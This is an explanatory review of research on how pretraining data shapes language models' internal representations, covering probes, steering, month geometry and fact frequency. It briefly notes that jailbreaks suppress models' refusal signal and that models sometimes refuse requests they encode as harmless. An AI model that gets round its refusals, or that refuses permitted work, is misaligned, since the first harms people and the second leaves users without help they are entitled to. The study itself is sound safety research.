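# Can changes to pretraining data shape how language models internally represent deception, harm and themselves?

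## What it means for a model to represent a concept, and how training data can be changed

A large language model is a neural network that learns to produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers first train it on trillions of words of web pages, papers and code, a stage called pretraining. They then train it to answer questions and refuse dangerous requests. Most work on making models safe happens in this later training. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that the effects of this later training often reach only the first few words of a reply, and that further training on harmless data can undo them. Some researchers therefore remove, rewrite or label harmful pages in the pretraining text and see whether the finished model is different.

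Changing a model's pretraining data may change how it behaves or how it internally represents concepts such as deception, harm and its own nature as an AI system. The internal change matters because it might persist even if later training removes the change in behaviour. Detecting it requires a definition of an internal representation and a way to measure one.

### From text to activations

A model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it holds a vector, a list of numbers. Olmo 3 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, uses 4,096 numbers per token and passes them through 32 layers, according to Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*. Each layer computes two updates and adds them to the vector. The attention update brings in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward update transforms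 the vector at each position separately. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step in symbols; in words it is:

new vector = old vector + attention update + feed-forward update

After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a score for each token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token slightly more probable.

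The vector at a given layer and token position is an activation. Its 4,096 numbers tend to encode information that improves prediction, though nobody decides in advance what they stand for. A story with a lying narrator continues differently from one with an honest narrator, so a model that encodes the difference can predict both better.

A representation is the way a model encodes a concept in its activations. The most common assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that each concept corresponds to a direction, a vector along which the concept's presence increases. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) applies this hypothesis to concepts ranging from sentiment to truthfulness. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) use a simplified mathematical model of text to show that next-token prediction and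 the usual training algorithm together favour linear encodings. They also confirm some of their theory's predictions in Meta's LLaMA-2 models. The hypothesis may not hold for every feature. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) separates a weak form, in which some features have approximate directions, from a strong form, in which nearly all do. An experiment on a single concept requires only that this concept has an approximate direction.

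### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose activations had two numbers instead of 4,096. A researcher collects passages that people have labelled harmful or harmless, records one activation for each passage, and averages each group. The harmful average is (4, 3) and the harmless average is (1, 1). Subtracting the second from the first gives (3, 2), which serves as the direction for harm. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used this difference-in-means method to find a direction for true statements.

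The same direction yields a linear probe, a linear classifier that predicts from an activation whether the concept is present. For an activation (x, y) the score is 3x + 2y. The harmful average scores 18 and the harmless average 5, so a natural threshold is the midpoint, 11.5. Here are four new passages:

| Passage | Activation | Score | Probe's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful A | (3, 2.5) | 14 | harmful |
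| Harmful B | (2, 2) | 10 | harmless |
| Harmless C | (2, 3) | 12 | harmful |
| Harmless D | (1, 3) | 9 | harmless |

Accuracy is only 50 per cent, because B and C fall on the wrong side of the threshold. But the harmful passage scores higher than the harmless one in three of the four possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. AUROC is the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one; random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. Because AUROC does not depend on the threshold, it is a convenient measure of separability, meaning how well a linear probe can tell two classes of text apart.

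Steering uses the direction to change the model's activations. Adding (3, 2) to the activation of passage D moves it from (1, 3) to (4, 5) and raises its score from 9 to 22. Every later layer then uses the altered vector. If the model's output depends on this direction, the text it generates should change.

The direction that best separates harmful from harmless passages may work poorly for steering the model. Suppose the passages also differ in formality, which spreads out the first number (variance 9) and hardly affects the second (variance 1). A classifier that minimises errors gives the first number less weight. Dividing each component by its variance turns (3, 2) into roughly (0.33, 2), which sorts passages better but no longer points from the harmless average to the harmful one. Logistic regression, the usual way to fit a probe, changes the direction in this way, as Marks and Tegmark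 point out.

### Three tests, from weakest to strongest

The least demanding test is whether a probe can detect the concept in passages outside its training data. A high score shows that the activations contain the information in linear form, but that information may come from individual words. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) notes that a probe can score well by memorising word identities, so researchers also run control tasks with random labels.

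Researchers can measure how much of a probe's accuracy the words in the input could explain. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained classifiers only on short runs of characters or words from the input and compared them with published probes. One group of probes predicted a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of a LLaMA-2 chat model with 94 to 98 per cent accuracy, while the text-only classifier reached 92 to 98 per cent. The probes may be detecting the model's representation of its user, but their accuracy isn't enough to show that. Similarly, because harmful pages contain harmful words, a probe for harm might only be detecting swearing.

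A stronger test is whether a probe still works on differently worded data. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on comparisons of numbers, such as the false claim that sixty-one is larger than seventy-four, and tested them on statements about what Spanish words mean in English. Accuracy stayed above 95 per cent in the 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2. Garg's re-examination found that a classifier using only the text predicts the label with 97 to 99 per cent accuracy within the number datasets, so a probe's high score there proves little. The transfer result is better evidence, because the text-only classifier drops to 49 per cent on the translations while the published probes reach 97. Many probes fail on reworded data, some when the only change is an added "not". Passing the test also does not settle exactly which concept a probe has found. Marks and Tegmark concede that they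 cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed" using their simple statements.

Neither test shows that the model uses the information. Later layers may ignore it, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns in a review of the field. The strongest of the three tests is therefore to steer along the direction and see whether behaviour changes. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B a statement to label TRUE or FALSE, added the truth direction to the activations of false statements, and recorded the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. They expressed the result as a share of the normal gap:

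effect = (false statements, steered − false statements, unsteered) ÷ (true statements − false statements, both unsteered)

An effect of 0 means that steering did nothing, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it did true ones. Adding a difference-in-means direction to false statements had an effect of 0.85, and the reverse test, subtracting it from true statements, had an effect of 0.97. *MURANO* (2026) repeated the experiment and obtained 0.88 and 0.98. A logistic-regression probe built from the same data had similar accuracy on the translation statements, but steering with its direction had effects of only 0.33 and 0.52, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

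*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar gap inside a single probe. It used a sparse autoencoder to split a true/false probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into narrow components. It then ranked the components by their alignment with the probe and, separately, by their influence on the model's answer. The two rankings overlapped by about 12 per cent. Switching off components that ranked high on both flipped up to 27 per cent of answers, compared with 6 per cent for an equal number that ranked high only for alignment with the probe and 1 per cent for random ones.

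Steering can also mislead. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) cautions that a direction estimated from limited examples can pick up concepts that occurred alongside the intended one. In a similar case, Marks and Tegmark found that a direction separating probable from improbable text produced steering effects of 0.70 and 0.54, even though it was a poor guide to truth on several datasets. Steering is therefore most convincing when the same direction also identifies the concept in new wording.

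### The stages of training

Olmo 3 7B is a useful example because its developers published the data for every stage of training. The model was first pretrained on 5.93 trillion tokens, mostly from web pages. Midtraining then used 100 billion tokens weighted towards mathematics, code and question answering. A third stage used 50 billion tokens and included many long documents. These stages produced a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant.

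Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues describe three successive stages: supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that meet a criterion such as a correct solution. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the post-training data for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens. On these figures, pretraining accounts for about 97 per cent of tokens.

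Pretraining, midtraining and post-training have no sharp boundaries. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition and uses the word for any phase between the other two. Olmo 3's midtraining data contains instructions and worked reasoning, partly to prepare the model for post-training. An experiment that adds documents "before post-training" may therefore have added them to the first trillion tokens or only to the last few billion.

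Training can also continue after the developer has finished. Benign fine-tuning is further training on harmless data, such as school mathematics problems, and it can accidentally weaken safety behaviour. Researchers often use it to test durability, meaning how much later training an effect survives.

### Ways of changing the data

Filtering removes text. In one of the training runs by Sam and colleagues, the model trains only on pages that an automated judge has rated safe. Even without a safety filter, a corpus has usually been filtered in other ways. For Olmo 3, filters for length, repetition, language and similar properties cut 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion before deduplication.

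Developers can also add new text. Sam and colleagues, for example, add short conversations in which someone asks for help with something harmful and receives a refusal with reasons. Another option is to reweight existing text by repeating some of it. Within each topic, the Olmo team repeated the best web pages up to seven times and discarded the bottom 40 per cent by quality.

Rewriting keeps a page's subject but changes how the page discusses it. In the same experiments, a small language model rewrites harmful pages to keep the useful facts and explain why acting on them would be dangerous. Tagging keeps the original text and adds markers to it. Sam and colleagues insert a special marker into harmful pages with a 5 per cent chance at each token position, so a 1,000-token page contains about 50 markers. A model trained on these pages learns to predict the marker in harmful contexts, and a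 generation procedure can then discard drafts in which the marker becomes likely.

Finally, researchers can introduce the same material at different points in training. Sam and colleagues trained models of 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens and introduced all their data changes at the start, after 20 per cent of training or after 60 per cent. Starting later also reduces the total amount of altered text, so timing and quantity change together. They acknowledge this but report that safety did not rise steadily with the amount of altered text.

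### Two claims that can fail separately

The idea that pretraining data can shape representations involves two claims. The encoding claim is that changing the data changes how the model encodes a concept. Testing it requires running the same probing and steering experiments on two models that differ only in their data. The durability claim is that the changed encoding persists through later training, and persists better than a change made by fine-tuning. Testing this requires measuring both models again after identical further training, and ideally comparing them with a third model that acquired the change through fine-tuning alone.

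The encoding claim may be true even if the durability claim is false, because post-training could reverse the change in how the model encodes the concept. The data may also produce a lasting habit, such as refusing requests that contain certain words, without changing the encoding.

A difference between two models' probe scores is hard to interpret unless both models were tested on the same passages. In small models that Garg trained on a statistical task, a probe's score fell from 0.64 to 0.40 when the test data changed. The best possible score on the new data was also lower, and the probe still reached about the same share of it, so the drop was not evidence of a damaged representation.

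### Why good behaviour is not evidence about encoding

A model's behaviour is much easier to measure than how it encodes a concept. For example, a researcher can send the model harmful requests and report the attack success rate, which is the share it complies with. A low rate does not necessarily mean that the model encodes harm well.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* found that chat models have one direction for the harmfulness of a request and a different one for refusing it. To tell them apart, the researchers followed harmless requests with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and steered the model as it answered. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although the same steering produces refusals on ordinary requests. Even without steering, models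 sometimes refuse requests that they encode as harmless. The researchers' summary also reports that some jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around refusals, suppress the refusal signal while the encoding of harm stays strong.

A model can also represent a concept without expressing it in its answers. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) describes models whose activations encode which of two things causes the other, but whose yes-or-no answers fail to express it. The probe in that study transferred from everyday examples to questions built on nonsense words, so familiar vocabulary cannot explain its success. Even flawless behaviour doesn't show how a network represents a concept. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) argues that a network can perform the same function with one reusable encoding of a concept or with several redundant fragments. Ordinary test questions would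 hardly reveal the difference.

Sam and colleagues measured internal representations and behaviour in the same set of models, and the two measures ranked the models differently. Linear probes separated safe from harmful text best in the models that received the altered data from the start of pretraining. With ordinary text generation, however, the base models that complied least with harmful requests were those that first received the altered data after 20 or 60 per cent of pretraining. The models that received it from the start were safest only when the generation procedure used the harm marker.

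## Months of the year: how word co-occurrence sets the geometry of a concept

The encoding claim needs a mechanism by which particular statistics in the training text produce a particular arrangement of vectors in the model. Researchers have worked one out in detail for the names of the months. In a language model, the activations for "January" to "December" lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive this circle from how often months appear near one another in text. They then delete those statistics and check whether the circle remains.

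The proofs concern word embedding models such as word2vec, which are far simpler than language models. A word embedding model gives each word one vector, whatever sentence the word appears in. It learns only from co-occurrence, the appearance of two words within the same stretch of text.

### From word counts to vectors

Let P(i) be the probability that a word picked from the corpus is word i, and P(i, j) the probability that a pair of nearby words is i and j. Karkada and colleagues count pairs up to 16 words apart in English Wikipedia and give closer pairs more weight. If words fell at random, P(i, j) would equal P(i) × P(j). The normalised co-occurrence matrix, M*, measures the departure from that baseline:

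M*(i, j) = [P(i, j) − P(i)P(j)] ÷ ½[P(i, j) + P(i)P(j)]

A pair that appears together exactly as often as chance predicts scores 0. A pair that appears together three times as often scores (3 − 1) ÷ 2 = 1, and a pair that never appears together scores −2. M* is close to an older measure, pointwise mutual information, which is the logarithm of P(i, j) ÷ (P(i)P(j)). The logarithm is minus infinity for pairs that never appear together, whereas M* stays between −2 and 2.

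*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) proved that training a close approximation of word2vec amounts to fitting word vectors to the matrix M*. The inner product of any two vectors (the sum of the products of their matching components) should be as close as possible to that pair's entry in M*. Vectors with 1,000 dimensions cannot reproduce every entry of a matrix for 25,000 words, so they can capture only part of its structure.

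What it selects depends on the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a pattern that assigns one number to each word and that the matrix only rescales: multiplying M* by the pattern gives the same pattern times a constant, the eigenvalue. The best fit in d dimensions keeps the d patterns with the largest positive eigenvalues and gives each word these coordinates:

coordinate of word i on dimension k = (value of word i in eigenvector k) × √(eigenvalue k)

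The model also learns the patterns one at a time, starting with those with the largest eigenvalues. The proof simplifies the word2vec objective and assumes a particular weighting of word pairs. But the simplified model, trained on two billion words of Wikipedia, closely matched word2vec in its features and its scores on standard tests.

### Why the months form a circle

Suppose that the M* entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February have the same entry as June and July. Call the entry for months d apart C(d). Now take a wave, a pattern that gives month m the value cos(2πkm/12) and so completes k cycles a year. When M* multiplies this wave, the months d ahead of m and d behind it contribute equally weighted terms, and the two together come to 2C(d) × cos(2πkd/12) × cos(2πkm/12). The second cosine is the original wave, and everything else is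 a constant. Waves are therefore eigenvectors, with

eigenvalue for k cycles a year = sum of C(d) × cos(2πkd/12) over all twelve offsets d

A sine wave of the same frequency has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs. Months close together co-occur more than months far apart, which gives the slowest wave, one cycle a year, the largest eigenvalue. Its cosine and sine supply the first two coordinates of each month:

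month m = radius × (cos(2πm/12), sin(2πm/12)), where radius = √(2 × eigenvalue ÷ 12)

These are twelve points on a circle, 30 degrees apart.

Four seasons make the arithmetic short. Let the invented kernel values be 1 for a season with itself, 0.1 for neighbouring seasons and −0.6 for opposite ones:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
| Spring | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
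| Summer | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Autumn | 0.1 | −0.6 | 0.1 | 1 |

Each row is the row above shifted by one place. The matrix has four eigenvectors:

| Pattern (winter, spring, summer, autumn) | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 + 0.1 − 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.6 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | 1 + 0.6 = 1.6 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | 1 − 0.1 − 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.2 |

The two patterns with the largest eigenvalue, 1.6, place the seasons on a circle of radius √(2 × 1.6 ÷ 4), or about 0.89, with winter at (0.89, 0), spring at (0, 0.89), summer at (−0.89, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.89). The pattern with eigenvalue 0.6 is the same for every season, so it disappears when the average vector is subtracted. The last pattern raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle shape. Before the average is subtracted, the inner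 products of the four-coordinate vectors reproduce the original matrix. For winter and summer, the inner product is −0.80 + 0.15 + 0.05 = −0.6.

Real text only approximates this symmetry. In a 17-million-token sample of Wikipedia, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, found that the interval between two months alone accounts for 87 per cent of the variation in month co-occurrence. Successive months were a median of 31 degrees apart on the circle, close to the predicted 30. Across the first four dimensions, the months' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 with the prediction, where 1 is a perfect match. Shuffling the month labels gave 0.35.

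Karkada and colleagues found the same circle inside Gemma 2 2B, a two-billion-parameter language model from Google, using the prompt "The month of the year is" followed by a month. The years from 1700 to 2020 form an open curve, as the theory predicts for a sequence that does not wrap around. In the Wikipedia word embeddings, that curve has kinks at the two World Wars because so many articles discuss those years. The kinks are a small natural example of the encoding claim, since uneven coverage in the corpus changed the shape of the representation.

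### Deleting the months' co-occurrences

If co-occurrence between months produces the circle, removing it ought to destroy the circle. Karkada and colleagues took M* for the 25,000 most frequent words in Wikipedia and set every entry between two months to zero, as though months met one another only by chance. They then computed embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and the inner products between their vectors closely approximated the entries that the researchers had deleted. (They left "May" out when choosing the plane of the circle, because its other meaning distorts its vector.)

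Other words had carried the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Time of year is a latent variable here, an unobserved quantity that affects how often many words appear. In the model that Karkada and colleagues propose, each seasonal word i has a peak date tᵢ, and its probability at date t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × [1 + g(t − tᵢ)]

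where g is highest at the peak and averages zero over the year. Averaging over all dates shows that the co-occurrence of any two seasonal words depends only on the gap between their peaks. The months follow the same rule as every other seasonal word, and the yearly wave runs through all of them.

The wave's eigenvalue and its gap from the eigenvalues of other patterns therefore grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Deleting the month entries changes only 12 × 12 = 144 numbers, however large the vocabulary. By the Davis–Kahan theorem, a change to a matrix can rotate its eigenvectors only slightly if the change is small compared with the gap between eigenvalues.

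The season example can be extended to put numbers on this. Add some further words for each season, let them follow the same kernel, and set every entry between two season names to zero. In the two leading dimensions, the season names then lie on a circle of the following radius:

| Other words per season | Radius after deletion (0.89 before) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.60 |
| 9 | 0.82 |
| 99 | 0.89 |

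Karkada and colleagues tested the explanation on real words. They recovered the order of the months from a matrix containing only the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, even with the month-to-month entries set to zero. They could not recover it using the words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season. The error shrank as they added more words alongside the months, and it shrank faster with seasonal words than with random ones.

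The limited number of dimensions also matters, because vectors with enough dimensions to reproduce M* exactly would reproduce the zeros as well. With fewer dimensions, the model has to keep the broad patterns and drop local exceptions. Language models also compress. Gemma 2 2B, for example, has a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens but only 2,304 numbers per activation.

### What follows for curation, by inference

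The removal test suggests that deleting explicit mentions of a concept may leave its geometry intact if many other words carry the same structure, though the researchers did not test this kind of filtering. For example, a filter might remove every sentence containing "lie" or "deceive" but leave those about alibis, forged signatures, bluffs and double agents. That would be a problem for a developer who wants to remove the concept, but it would help one who wants to filter out harmful pages and still have the model recognise harm.

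Applying the result for months to quite different concepts is an inference, and it could fail for several reasons. One is that the test removed less than a real filter would. Karkada and colleagues edited the table of statistics and left the text alone, so each month kept its associations with the other 24,988 words. A filter that deletes whole pages also deletes the helper words on them. The same paper cites some evidence from edited text, a 2020 experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which analogies such as king and queen survived the removal of every sentence containing both words. But that experiment also removed less than a real filter would, because sentences containing only one of the words remained.

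Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied a setting closer to real language model training. They trained 300-million-parameter transformers, the type of network behind current language models, from scratch on altered text. Each model was trained on 10 billion tokens of educational web pages. The concept they studied was the last digit of a number. They used a linear probe to predict it from the number's token embedding, the vector that enters the first layer, and scored the probe from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect classification).

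| Change to the training text | Association removed | Probe score |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 85.4 |
| At most one number in each sequence | numbers with other numbers | 45.0 |
| Numbers exchanged between sequences | numbers with the surrounding text | 28.8 |
| Every number redrawn at random | both | about 0 |

The second row is the nearest equivalent to deleting the month-to-month entries. The structure survived but was much weaker, at least for the last digit. The score for a probe of odd and even numbers fell less, from 96.1 to 85.9. Part of the loss may come from shorter context, since cutting the text into 64-token windows by itself lowered the last-digit score to 72.0. Removing the numbers' associations with the surrounding text weakened the structure more, and removing both kinds of association left no structure the probe could detect. For curation, the surrounding vocabulary therefore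 matters at least as much as the explicit mentions.

The same experiments also show that a visible pattern can mislead. The number embeddings repeated with periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every condition, including the one with random numbers, because some numbers are more common than others. An older kind of network, the LSTM, showed an even stronger repeating pattern after training on the unaltered text, yet its probe score was close to zero. The LSTM developed the separable classes that the transformer learned from identical data only after the researchers changed its design, so the statistics of the text alone do not determine the geometry. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months also show a visible pattern without usable structure.

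### From calendars to categories

Months, years and places are also unusual concepts because each word has an agreed position. Many safety-relevant concepts look more like categories. For example, forgery is a kind of fraud, and fraud is a kind of crime. Nava and Wyart (2026) extend the theory to such relations in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They measure the distance between two nouns on WordNet, a database that links each noun to more general ones, and find that M* falls roughly exponentially as the distance grows.

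Their main example is a small tree with "organism" at the top, "plant" and "animal" below it, and "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish" at the bottom. The leading eigenvector has the same sign for all seven words. The next one separates plants from animals, and those after it separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. The broad split comes first because it involves more words. On the decay curve that Nava and Wyart fitted, the contrast between plants and animals involves six words and has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, while the contrast between birds and fish involves two words and has an eigenvalue of about 1.8.

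The researchers then sampled thousands of fifteen-word trees from WordNet. The leading eigenvectors matched the prediction better than shuffled labels did, both in word2vec-style embeddings and in the vectors that Google's Gemma 2B uses to score possible next tokens. Park and colleagues had earlier found that the difference between a narrower concept and its parent, such as "bird" and "animal", lies at nearly a right angle to the parent's direction. They explained this by how a model needs to use its concepts. But vectors built from the fitted decay curve alone show nearly the same right angles, so finding them in a language model is weak evidence for a special mechanism that handles hierarchy.

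Together with *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), which covers binary attributes such as singular versus plural, this extends the theory well beyond time and place. It also suggests that if broad distinctions involve more words, filtering out text should blur fine distinctions first. For example, a filtered model might still separate crime from commerce after losing the difference between two kinds of fraud. None of these studies tested this, and whether a model encodes an individual fact, rather than a broad category, may depend on how often the fact appears.

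Whether a sentence is deceptive depends on what the speaker believes, so the same words can be honest from one person and a lie from another. Counts of word pairs could teach a model the vocabulary of deception, with "fraud" near "forgery", without giving it a way to tell when a speaker is lying.

### From word embeddings to full language models

In a language model, attention makes the vector for "October" change with its context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) measures how much of the geometry remains predictable without that context. Each layer's attention update comes from several parallel units called heads. For each head, Adler, Byers and Crovella averaged the attention from one token to another over a corpus. They call this table of averages the attention mean field.

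They then put the fixed averages in place of real attention and ran the calculation layer by layer, starting from the input embeddings, to predict the average activation of each of the 1,000 commonest tokens. For comparison they repeated the calculation with plain co-occurrence counts in place of the averages, and again with each token processed alone. The scores are cosine similarities with the true averages, over all layers:

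| Substitute for attention | GPT-2 | Gemma-2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged attention | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| No context | 0.80 | 0.69 |

Co-occurrence counts closed about a third of the gap between no context and averaged attention in GPT-2, and about a quarter in Gemma-2. In Qwen-3-14B they did worse than no context, but a numerical instability in the first layer makes that result hard to interpret. Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence alone cannot explain a language model's geometry. But their comparison is mostly about how attention reshapes the geometry, because even the no-context version starts from trained embeddings, which may already contain much of what the model learned from co-occurrence.

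The link to word statistics is strongest at the start of training. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) derives formulas for a transformer's early weights from three statistics of the corpus: which token tends to follow which, which tokens are interchangeable, and which tokens appear together over longer stretches of text. Weights learned from natural text closely matched the formulas, even somewhat beyond the early phase.

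Adler and colleagues took Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies from throughout training, and replaced attention with an averaged version that ignores word order. For roughly the first 100 training steps, or about 200 million tokens, this made almost no difference to how well the models predicted text. The models were improving quickly during this period, but only by using information about which tokens were present. The substitution began to worsen predictions soon after step 128, at the same point in models of 160 million, 1.4 billion and 12 billion parameters.

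By the end of training, the largest Pythia model predicted text better than the smallest, but all three models performed about equally when their attention was averaged. The larger model's advantage therefore came from computation that depends on the particular context, which a theory based on word pairs doesn't cover. Recognising that a speaker is lying probably requires this kind of computation.

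## Facts in OLMo's corpus: how often a pair must appear before it is encoded linearly

Researchers can use facts to compare word counts with the activations of a full language model. For example, the fact "Miles Davis plays the trumpet" links two terms, and a program can count how often they appear together. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted thousands of such terms in the training data of OLMo, an earlier generation of the Allen Institute's open models. They then measured how the models encoded the facts at several points in training.

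### A relation as a linear map

A single direction can separate harmful text from harmless text, but it cannot encode which instrument each musician plays, because the answer differs from one musician to the next. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, described such relations with a linear relational embedding (LRE). This is one formula that turns the activation for any subject into the activation for the matching object:

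o ≈ βWs + b

In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", s is the activation at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer, and o is the final-layer activation from which the model predicts "trumpet". The matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. To find W, researchers calculate how much each number in o changes when each number in s changes slightly, and average the results over eight musicians. To find b, they subtract the contribution of s from o and average what remains. W tends to underestimate how strongly o responds to s, so the factor β corrects for that.

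Many non-linear layers lie between s and o, so one matrix might not work for all musicians. Two scores measure how well the matrix works. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the formula and the full model predict the same next token. Causality is how often the model's prediction switches as intended when researchers edit s. They run the formula backwards to find the change in s that should turn "trumpet" into "guitar", then make that change inside the model.

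Suppose s had two numbers, the first encoding the instrument and the second the birthplace, and o had only one. Let the formula be o = 2 × (first number) + 1, with β set to 1:

| Subject | s | o | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miles Davis | (3, 5) | 7 | trumpet |
| Cat Stevens | (1, 2) | 3 | guitar |
| Miles Davis, edited | (1, 5) | 3 | guitar, if the LRE is right |

Lowering o from 7 to 3 requires lowering the first number by 2, which doesn't change the birthplace. The edit counts as a success if the real model then continues "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar".

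Merullo and colleagues rely mainly on causality, because faithfulness can be high when a model gives the same answer to everything, as early checkpoints often do. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, had a similar problem with presidents' years of birth and election. Faithfulness was 100 per cent only because the LRE and the model both predicted the space before the number. When the researchers moved the space into the prompt, the scores fell to 74 and 79 per cent.

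Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations. For 48 per cent of these relations, they found LREs that matched the model's answers for most subjects. For others, such as a company's chief executive, the model gave correct answers that the LREs could not reproduce. Merullo and colleagues asked whether the training data explains the difference.

### Counting names in two trillion tokens

They used the 25 factual relations in the same dataset, from countries' capitals to people's mothers, with 10,488 different subjects and objects. They left one relation out of the analysis because 74 per cent of its answers were "Antarctica". The main models were OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B, at eight checkpoints between 41 billion and 2 trillion tokens. They also tested GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model trained on a different public corpus.

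Because the OLMo developers published the exact order of the training data, the researchers could count how often each pair had appeared by each checkpoint. They counted a co-occurrence whenever both names appeared in the same training sequence, the fixed-length block of text the model processes at once. The search took about a day on 900 processors. For GPT-J, they had to count co-occurrences within whole documents instead. The two methods agreed closely on OLMo's data, though counting by document gave slightly higher numbers.

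The counts include any sequence that names both halves of a pair, even if it doesn't state the fact that links them. A sequence that mentions Miles Davis and a trumpet counts even if somebody else is playing the trumpet. Exact searches also miss indirect mentions. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, give the example of the Buffalo Bills, a football team that articles often call "Buffalo" or just "the team". Searching for more aliases adds false matches, and in the worst case only 27 per cent of the passages retrieved were about the right subject.

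### Correlations and thresholds

A relation's average number of subject-object co-occurrences correlated with its causality score at 0.82, compared with 0.66 for counts of the subject alone and 0.59 for counts of the object alone. Squaring these correlations shows that the three counts account for about 67, 44 and 35 per cent of the variation in causality scores, respectively.

Merullo and colleagues treat a causality score above 0.9 as nearly perfect linearity. Relations consistently reached it above these average counts:

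| Model | Co-occurrences per pair |
|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J (6B) | about 2,000 |
| OLMo-1B | about 4,000 |

Some relations below the threshold also had good LREs. Over OLMo-7B's full training run, 1,000 co-occurrences is one per two billion tokens. The smallest model needed the most co-occurrences, possibly because of its size, but three models are too few to tell.

The stage of training did not matter. Relations whose pairs had passed the threshold by 41 billion tokens, about 2 per cent of the way through training, were very likely to have strong LREs at that point. Merullo and colleagues tracked the counts as they accumulated in existing training runs. They did not move text from one stage to another, so their result does not show that a developer could add the same text at any stage with the same effect.

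Linear encoding and accuracy usually developed together, but either could lag behind the other. Given five examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 per cent of stars, but the causality score was only 44 per cent. Stars and their constellations had appeared together about 21 times on average. For foods and their countries of origin, one checkpoint had a causality score of 65 per cent but an accuracy of only 42 per cent.

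Later evidence supports a link with frequency but not the exact ranking of the counts. Gottesman and colleagues trained models of up to one billion parameters on Wikipedia, after software had marked which person, place or thing each phrase referred to. The number of passages containing both subject and answer tracked correct answers better than either count alone. Rohweder and colleagues measured LREs in Olmo 3 7B and found a different order:

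| Count compared with faithfulness | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Object alone | 0.57 |
| Subject and object together | 0.46 |
| Subject alone | 0.14 |

They measured faithfulness, counted whole documents and included looser associations, such as the religion that a first name suggests, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. They also found a score that predicted faithfulness better than any of the counts, with a correlation of 0.74. To compute it, they estimated which continuations the model was likely to produce after a phrase such as "Miles Davis is known for", without specifying the relation to be tested, and checked how highly the correct one ranked. An LRE may therefore work well when the answer is already among the model's most likely continuations for a name. Frequent co-occurrence is one plausible reason an answer would rank that highly.

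The measured linearity also depends on the test. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (Valer, Gresele and colleagues, 2026) used a different probe and found that the results varied with the model, the layer and the wording of the relation. The figure of 1,000 is best taken as a rough value for one method and one set of prompts.

### Predicting the corpus from the model

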